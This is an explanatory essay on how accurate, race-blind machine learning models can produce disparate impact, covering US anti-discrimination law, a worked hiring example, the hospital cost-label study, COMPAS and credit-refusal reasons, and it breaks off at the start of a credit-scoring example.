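# Detecting discrimination in accurate machine learning models, and what explanations can and cannot show

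## How an accurate and neutral model can discriminate

Employers, lenders, hospitals and governments use machine learning models to help decide whom to hire, lend to, treat or investigate. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules in such a model by finding the patterns in thousands of past cases that best predict the outcome. The model then applies those patterns to new people. It can be right most of the time and have no field for race or sex, yet still turn away qualified members of one group far more often than qualified members of another. US law calls unjustified harm of this sort disparate impact, and European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

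Such harm is hard to notice because the inputs don't include group membership and accuracy, the usual measure of quality, can stay high. People mostly look for it with explanations or audits. An explanation describes why a model gave the output it did, for one person or in general. An audit tests a system against a stated standard, for instance by comparing how often it selects people from different groups.

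### Intent and effect

The more familiar kind of discrimination is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, an employer might throw away applications from women. For some years after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it was unclear whether Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment, prohibited anything beyond disparate treatment. A case from a power station in Draper, North Carolina, settled the question.

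*Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) concerned a Duke Power Company station that had 95 employees when the case began, 14 of them Black. The Supreme Court recounted that until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. The company then replaced that rule with requirements that applied to workers of every race. Anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor needed a high school diploma, and new employees who wanted a job outside Labor also had to pass two aptitude tests, which the company introduced on the day the law took effect.

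Far fewer Black workers than white workers could meet Duke Power's requirements. In North Carolina, according to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found in another case that 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests Duke Power used. The Court of Appeals had upheld the requirements because it saw no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school. But it reversed the decision, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

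Duke Power lost because it could not show that its requirements were related to the work. Nobody at the company had studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the workforce in general. Employees who had never finished high school continued to do the better jobs well. The Court added that employers may test applicants and may prefer the better qualified, as long as the test reasonably measures performance in the job.

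### The three steps

*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer. In *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the Supreme Court lightened it: an employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was no good. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, from 2009, has a compact statement of the resulting test:

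1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another available practice would serve the employer's legitimate needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

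A disparity alone is therefore not illegal, and an employer with a good enough reason may keep a practice that produces one. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, lists separate US statutes for employment, housing, credit and education, each with its own protected groups. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. In 2023, the EEOC issued guidance that applied the doctrine to algorithmic hiring tools, because it considered a program that screens applicants to be a selection procedure like any other. The US Justice Department has since challenged the doctrine itself, and its Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on June 9, 2026, which Morenoff (2026) discusses.

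The word "particular" in the first step is hard to apply when the practice is a model. Swisher (2026) notes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that if a model combines a hundred inputs, the disparity may come from how they interact rather than from any single input. Under the 1991 Act, a plaintiff who can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process as one practice, and a model with a hundred interacting inputs seems likely to qualify. But the plaintiff has to show first that the elements cannot be separated, usually without access to the model.

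### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and exactly half of each group are qualified. The employer screens them with a model that has no information about group membership. Suppose also that the truth about everyone's qualifications is available, which in real life it hardly ever is. The model's decisions come out like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
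| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, selected | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| Qualified, rejected | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified, selected | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 380 | 100 | 480 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 46% |

The model's overall accuracy is 92 percent, from 440 correct selections and 480 correct rejections. This is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the applicants: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants. If it made up a twentieth and the model treated each group as before, overall accuracy would rise to 94.25 percent.

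Accuracy also counts a wrong rejection and a wrong selection as the same mistake. In group A the model makes 20 of each, so it selects as many people as are qualified. In group B all 40 errors are wrong rejections, so a qualified member of B has a 40 percent chance of rejection, eight times the 5 percent that a qualified member of A faces. A different model that makes 32 errors of each kind in A and 8 of each kind in B is also 92 percent accurate. An employer who compared the two models on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either, even though the second selects exactly half of each group.

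The employer also wouldn't learn much from watching the people it hires. All 60 recruits from group B are qualified, compared with 380 of the 400 from group A, so a manager going by experience might well conclude that the model is especially good at picking people from B. The 40 mistakes are qualified applicants the model rejected, and employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

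Comparing selection rates does show the problem. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 30 / 50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. With A's rate at 50 percent, the model would have had to select at least 80 people from B to pass, but it selected 60. Swisher calls the threshold a policy choice about how much disparity deserves scrutiny; it has no deeper derivation. The Guidelines may not last. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule for November rescinding the agency's interpretive parts of them.

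Courts also want to know whether a gap could be luck. The usual check is a two-proportion z test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups really had the same chance. That common chance is 460 / 1,000, or 0.46, so

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.20 / 0.0394 ≈ 5.1

Statisticians conventionally treat values beyond about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. A value of 5.1 would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

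The two checks can disagree because the z statistic grows with the number of applicants and the impact ratio does not. If the example had only 40 applicants from A and 10 from B, and the model selected 20 and 3 of them, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would fall to about 1.1 and the gap could easily be luck. A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule by chance. A very large employer can also pass it despite a systematic gap. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50 and 48 percent, the ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold, but z is almost 9.

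Both checks use only the decisions and the applicants' groups, not their qualifications. So they bear on the first step of the legal test but don't show whether the employer has a good reason for the gap. In the example, the employer has no good reason, because the groups are equally qualified. The alternative model with the same accuracy and equal selection rates would give a plaintiff what they need at the third step, if someone could find it.

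### How the disparity gets in

A model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the standard account of how this happens. The two scholars had set out the argument for the EEOC a year earlier, with hiring examples, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). Barocas and Selbst go through the stages of building a model and show how discrimination can enter at each one.

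Discrimination can begin with the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but training a model requires something measurable, such as sales, months in the job or a supervisor's rating. Reasonable people can disagree about which measure to use, and different measures can favour different groups. If a firm defines a good employee as one who stays for five years without a break, that definition disadvantages people who take parental leave, whatever the model does afterwards.

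A model can learn past prejudice from its training data. If an employer used to reject applicants from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will score applicants from such colleges lower. If supervisors underrated disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, the training procedure cannot detect the error because it treats the ratings as correct. The data can also underrepresent a group. If a firm has employed few older people, and the successful ones have different credentials from the successful younger ones, the model will mostly learn the younger workers' credentials.

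Prejudice in the labels can hide the discrimination in the worked example. Suppose the 40 qualified members of B whom the model rejected resemble past employees whom supervisors had unfairly rated as poor, so the records count all 40 as unqualified. Measured against those records, the model now makes no mistakes in group B. Its overall accuracy rises to 96 percent, and a developer who checked each group separately would find 95 percent for A and 100 percent for B. The selection rates are still 50 and 30 percent, but the gap now appears justified because the records also put the share of qualified people at 50 and 30 percent. Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC of this problem. There is no unbiased data to compare the model with, so it will perform well on standard tests of validity.

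The choice of inputs can also lead a model to discriminate. No employer can collect everything that matters about a person, and the details that work well for judging most applicants may work badly for a minority. Barocas and Selbst cite the reputation of an applicant's university. It reveals little about skill, and members of some protected groups attend famous universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on it will miss more of those groups' capable members. Better information exists, but it costs money, while the name of the university is free. The most natural explanation for the 40 wrong rejections in the example may be that the model relies on a credential that nearly all of A's qualified members have and many of B's lack.

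The last way discrimination can enter a model is through proxies, inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also be a good indicator of race. Evolv left it out of its model for that reason, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admit that they have no rule for such cases. Nobody has settled how strongly an input must correlate with race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may use it anyway.

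A dishonest employer could exploit any of this deliberately and use the mathematics to hide the intent. Barocas and Selbst thought this was the smaller danger, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would bother to disguise it this way.

Barocas and Selbst argue that the legal consequences depend on whether the model is "too good" or "not good enough". A model that works through proxies can be too good. It accurately predicts something the employer may legitimately want to know, so it will probably survive the second step, even though its accuracy reflects existing inequality. A model with faulty data or thin inputs is not good enough. At the third step, the plaintiff could argue that the same model with the fault repaired is a less discriminatory alternative, but must first identify the fault. If the employer bought the software from a vendor and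 cannot change it, a court may also hesitate to say that the employer "refuses" to use something better. This was a forecast, made before courts had dealt with many such models, but the reasoning does not depend on any particular technology.

### Why deleting race does not help

Computer scientists call removing characteristics such as race and sex from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness," and most regard this obvious precaution as naive, Xiang notes in the *Tennessee Law Review*. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies for them, but it dropped the language on algorithms from the final rule.

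Deleting the race column leaves an unfair supervisor's rating in the records, along with the shortage of older employees and the reliance on university names, because the harm in these cases did not come from that column.

Deleting race from the inputs can even make a model rely more on proxies for it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral practice is useful to the discriminator at least partly because of its disparate impact. Commuting distance would not meet this definition if it predicted resignations only because long commutes are tiring, since it would then be useful even in a city without segregation. But suppose that supervisors have rated Black employees unfairly. Race then helps to predict the ratings, and once race is removed, a postcode helps to predict them because it partly reveals race. Training will give weight to the postcode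 for that reason, but the firm will know only that postcodes improve its predictions.

Weak proxies can also add up. In the worked example, an applicant picked at random has a 20 percent chance of belonging to group B. Learning one fact about the applicant that is one and a half times as common in B as in A raises the chance to only 27 percent. Ten such facts, if they are independent and all suggest B, raise it to more than 93 percent. Real inputs overlap a great deal, so the true figure is usually lower, by an amount that has to be measured. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng and colleagues found that additional electronic health records gave little further information about patients' race and ethnicity, which remained hard to determine. Large datasets therefore don't necessarily contain enough information to identify race. But a model can produce a large gap without a perfect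 proxy, and it needs no proxy if the fault lies in the label or the sample.

Swisher proposes measuring how much information the model's output carries about group membership, instead of searching for individual proxies. The measure is mutual information, which is zero if the decision reveals nothing about the group and, for two groups of equal size, one bit if it reveals the group completely. In Swisher's illustration, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits, well above a suggested ceiling of 0.1. The method is attractive because it treats the model as a whole, but the ceiling would need to be far lower. The worked example, with its impact ratio of 0.6, gives only about 0.019 bits and would pass.

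Deleting race from the data also makes it impossible to compare the groups. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, explains that avoiding disparate treatment requires a decision-maker to ignore protected characteristics, while avoiding disparate impact requires it to consider them. This conflict arose in *Ricci*, where the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the white candidates had done much better than the Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. Counting outcomes by race is a much milder step, but a cautious company may still prefer not to hold the data.

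### Who can see what

Even someone determined to find discrimination in a model may not be able to, because the model may be opaque. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why machine learning models are opaque: secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the models.

Companies keep models secret to protect them from competitors and to stop people from gaming them. This secrecy doesn't affect the developers, but an employer who licenses the model may see only scores, and a rejected applicant sees only the refusal. A court can order the company to disclose the details, but usually only after a plaintiff has made a plausible case, and the best evidence for that case is often among the details the company keeps secret.

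Even if everything were published, most people still couldn't assess the model, because reading code and statistics is a specialist's skill. Judges and applicants would both need an expert, and the applicant would have to pay for one. A developer who can read the code may never have heard of disparate impact, and so may never run the short calculation that would reveal it.

Complexity is different because the developers cannot follow the model either. A training procedure sets thousands or billions of numerical weights to reduce prediction errors, and nothing in it requires that a person be able to understand the result. Burrell's example, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, does not break the task down as a person might, by looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar. A developer with full access to a hiring model of this sort may be unable to say why one applicant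 scored lower than another. A court then cannot get the answer from any document or witness, and even a sincere reason given to an applicant may be a simplification.

Explanation methods are mainly meant to deal with complexity. Many are feature attributions, which divide a model's score among its inputs. Shapley values are the best-known kind. For one of the 40 qualified people from group B whom the model wrongly rejected, a feature attribution might correctly show that the applicant lost points for an unfamiliar university and a gap in employment. All 40 could receive accurate explanations like this without learning that the model selects 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

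An outcome audit, which compares a system's decisions across groups without examining how the model works, would find that gap in minutes. But it requires a full list of decisions with each applicant's group. Applicants never have that list, and neither does an employer that has stopped recording race in order to be neutral.

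## A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

Outsiders rarely get the records they need to audit a commercial model properly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had its inputs and scores, the outcome it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. The algorithm did not use race and predicted that outcome well, but it passed over Black patients who were sicker than some of the white patients it selected.

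### The programme and the score

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Because it is hard to work out who those patients are, hospitals assume they are the ones with the greatest needs, so an algorithm only has to predict need. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year.

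At the academic hospital in the study, the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The claims included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

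The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. All had insurance. Many had scores for more than one year, so the data contained about 100,000 yearly records, 11.9 percent of them for Black patients.

### Equal scores, unequal health

If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26 percent more than white patients, who averaged 3.8.

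A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, so the laboratory results are a useful second check. They also showed that Black patients were sicker at any given score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The team used earlier clinical research to calculate that the gap in blood pressure corresponded to a 7.6 percent difference in mortality and the gap in blood sugar to a 30 percent difference.

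The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this affected places on the programme. They replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the exchange until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The second figure shows how large the gap in health was, but a real model would probably not reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, and never brought in a sick white patient from below the threshold.

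The usual comparison of selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the records and 17.7 percent of those above the threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. The impact ratio is about 0.63, with white patients as the group selected less often. Comparing selection rates works when the groups are equally qualified, as they were in the hiring example earlier. Here the Black patients were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients. The algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients, but at a far lower rate than their health warranted.

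### Cost as the label

The algorithm's label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This is a natural choice because sick people generally cost more to treat, insurers already hold the figures, and one aim of the programmes is to save money.

But spending measures the care people receive, which can fall short of the care they need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, while more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers could not determine why, but they cite several likely reasons from earlier work. Poorer patients may struggle to get care even with insurance, because they live far from a clinic or cannot leave work. Relationships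 with doctors also matter. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

The algorithm therefore predicted, correctly, that a Black patient would cost less than an equally sick white patient, and the hospital treated the lower predicted cost as a sign of better health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term "label bias" for a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one people care about. Random errors in a label do much less damage because they do not consistently raise or lower any one group's scores.

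Statisticians would describe the same fault in terms of calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the condition is

average of Y given R, for Black patients = average of Y given R, for white patients

The condition nearly holds if Y is cost but fails if Y is health. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, the two groups differed by one chronic condition on average.

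### Why accuracy tests and explanations would not have helped

Developers normally test a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. This algorithm's predicted costs matched actual costs well, and testing each race separately would have shown the same. More data or a better training procedure would only have made the algorithm reproduce the gap in spending more exactly. The Society of Actuaries independently compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one. It also judged accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison would not have revealed the problem either.

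If the hospital had also asked for a feature attribution of a patient's score, a truthful one might have listed last year's costs, a diagnosis of heart failure and several expensive medications. Race would not have appeared, and a doctor would have found every item sensible. The attribution would have explained why the algorithm predicted high spending, but the fault was in using spending to measure need. The list also could not have included treatment that the patient needed but never received, because such treatment leaves no insurance claim.

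The most reassuring item on that list may have been one of the most harmful. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, using the hospital study's public data, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 inputs. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic information. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

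This goes against the common belief that additional information can only improve a prediction. The belief is right about the label but can be wrong about the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a condition under which dropping an input helps. Compare people who are alike on all the other inputs. If the input then rises with the label while the true outcome falls, or the reverse, or if it has no relation to the true outcome at all, the model predicts the true outcome better without it. (The proof assumes that the input enters the prediction in a straight line.)

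Their main example comes from policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. Past spending probably works similarly. If two patients have identical diagnoses, the one who spent more last year is likely to spend more again, but isn't necessarily sicker.

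*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost label, and that compliance staff may not have understood fairness metrics well enough to audit the algorithm. The first suggestion is plausible. But a compliance team that understood the metrics could have compared selection rates, checked calibration against cost and still approved the algorithm. It would have found the problem only by linking the scores to medical records, and it would have needed a reason to do that.

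### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For patients held back from training, the table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3 percent whom each model ranked highest.

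| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes fairly well, and a developer could defend any of the labels, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. At the third step of the legal test for disparate impact, a plaintiff could offer the last model as a less discriminatory alternative. A hospital might reply that its purpose is to save money, which the first model serves better. But these programmes do not lower every kind of spending. They mostly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care, so the avoidable-cost label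 matches their purpose more closely. That label also selects more Black patients than the first model's.

Doctors had a say in enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen. A doctor sees one patient and one score at a time, so a pattern across thousands of patients is very hard to notice.

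The researchers contacted the vendor only after they had finished. The vendor repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. When the study came out, the researchers were working with the vendor, without pay, to bring the improvement into later versions of the product.

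### What US health rules require

The vendor cooperated voluntarily. Since then, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. Section 92.210 of the 2024 rules, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the rule also covers tools that determine eligibility for care, and even paper flowcharts.

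A duty to identify tools by their suspicious inputs is poorly suited to detecting label bias. It would cover the algorithm in the study, but only because the inputs included age and sex. A version without those two inputs could have the same racial gap, and the duty would not cover it, though the general prohibition on discrimination would still apply.

The current scope of that prohibition is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rules because HHS had exceeded its authority on gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect. More important for cases like this one, on July 23, 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability in its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The change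 took effect immediately and, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, without the usual public comment period.

The Section 1557 rules require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The July change therefore probably narrows the Section 1557 rules too, at least for race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but nobody has suggested that the vendor or the hospital intended to discriminate. A hospital that adopted a cost-based score in good faith today would probably face little risk of HHS enforcement over the score's racial effects.

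### When the label is sound

The hospital algorithm accurately predicted the wrong thing. Accuracy is a much better defence when the label measures what matters, though even then it does not remove the disparity.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 400 from A and 280 from B can do it. A perfect model selects exactly those 680 people. Its selection rates are 40 and 28 percent, so its impact ratio is 28 / 40 = 0.7, and it fails the four-fifths rule even though it makes no mistakes. Any perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome, so its impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without rejecting anyone qualified from A, the employer would have to select at least 320 people from B, including at least 40 who could not do the job.

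A plaintiff could use these figures at the first step of the legal test. But the employer would have a strong case for business necessity, and any alternative with a smaller gap would have to make mistakes. A large gap in selection rates therefore does not prove that an accurate model is unjustified. Accuracy also cannot rule out a disparate impact, because the label may be wrong.

An employer who relies on accuracy should first have to show that the label is sound, since prejudiced ratings can make a gap like this one look justified. Obermeyer and colleagues list similar doubts about other labels, including arrests, which partly reflect where police look for crime. Even a correct label can reflect earlier unfairness. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that if employers discriminate against disabled people, some of those people will find it harder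 to repay a loan. A lender's records of missed payments would then be accurate, but discrimination would still have caused part of the difference between the groups.

### COMPAS and the choice between kinds of fairness

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot spread its mistakes evenly by every reasonable measure. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score from one to ten that US courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races.

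Both can be right. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 and 280 will reoffend, and a score that rates each person as high or low risk. The score is calibrated, so in both groups 60 percent of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those rated low risk. It must therefore rate 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high risk. In the first group, 200 of the 600 people who do not reoffend are rated high risk, or a third. In the second, 80 of 720 are, or a ninth. The score also misses 25 percent of the first group's reoffenders and 57 percent of the second's. Moving people between the levels could equalise these error rates, but a high score would then no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan (who also worked on the hospital study) and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score can be calibrated and have equal error rates only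 if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. COMPAS is only about 65 percent accurate.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute many researchers' conclusion that making such a score fairer must reduce its accuracy, and with it public safety. COMPAS is a trade secret, so they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model thought to resemble it, on the data ProPublica had published. Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk category in those data and about 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions, so training had widened the gap. They then looked for versions of the model that rated Black and other defendants as high risk equally often. The version that came closest was 31 percent less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5 percent less accurate for everyone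 else.

That looks like the loss of accuracy the critics had predicted. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the measure of accuracy is biased. Developers of these models use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but rearrest depends on policing as well as on what people do. A model can therefore get worse at predicting rearrest without getting any worse at predicting crime.

This is a good reason not to treat the lost accuracy as a measured harm to the public. It could still be harmful, depending on how far arrests differ from offences in each group. The hospital researchers could settle a similar question because they had blood tests to compare with the spending records. No such comparison is possible for crime, because reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who offends. Different rearrest rates therefore do not establish that the groups reoffend at different rates, or show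 whether a score that predicted actual offending would face the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

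## What the reasons for a credit refusal reveal

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give applicants the reasons for refusing them credit, so lending is a good area for studying how much explanations reveal about discrimination.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age and marital status. In 1976, Congress amended it to require lenders to explain refusals. According to a Senate report and court decisions quoted in the Federal Register (2022), this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants how to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

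The first purpose makes most sense for disparate treatment. A lender who refused someone because of race would have to invent another reason, and a court could check that reason against the file. In a case of disparate impact, the lender may have nothing to hide, and the true reason will usually sound harmless.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. It must announce its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give its reasons then or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the applicant then has 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to answer. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise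 a credit limit.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, lenders using a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

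### Guidance on complex models

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law does not permit lenders to use models so complex that the lenders cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau discussed post-hoc explanations, which analysts produce by probing a finished model. Because these explanations only approximate the model, the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, and the bureau warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

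A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the real one is missing. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A footnote adds that using a factor may still be unlawful even if the lender discloses it accurately. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so a lender that gives profession as its reason could comply fully with the duty to give reasons while using a proxy for sex.

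The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, described the decision as "not necessarily final". The circulars drew most of their argument from the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons, so a lender that cannot explain its model still takes a legal risk. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) adds that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted some of the withdrawn positions. The bureau's 2026 credit rule concerns a separate matter, liability for disparate impact.

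Newer rules do not fill the gap. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the current US administration's term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Colorado goes further and will require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

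Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC for ignoring models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The audits would probably be better than the explanations at uncovering disparate impact.

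### Three ways to explain a refusal

Suppose a lender calculates a score for each applicant as

score = 2 × income + 3 × credit history

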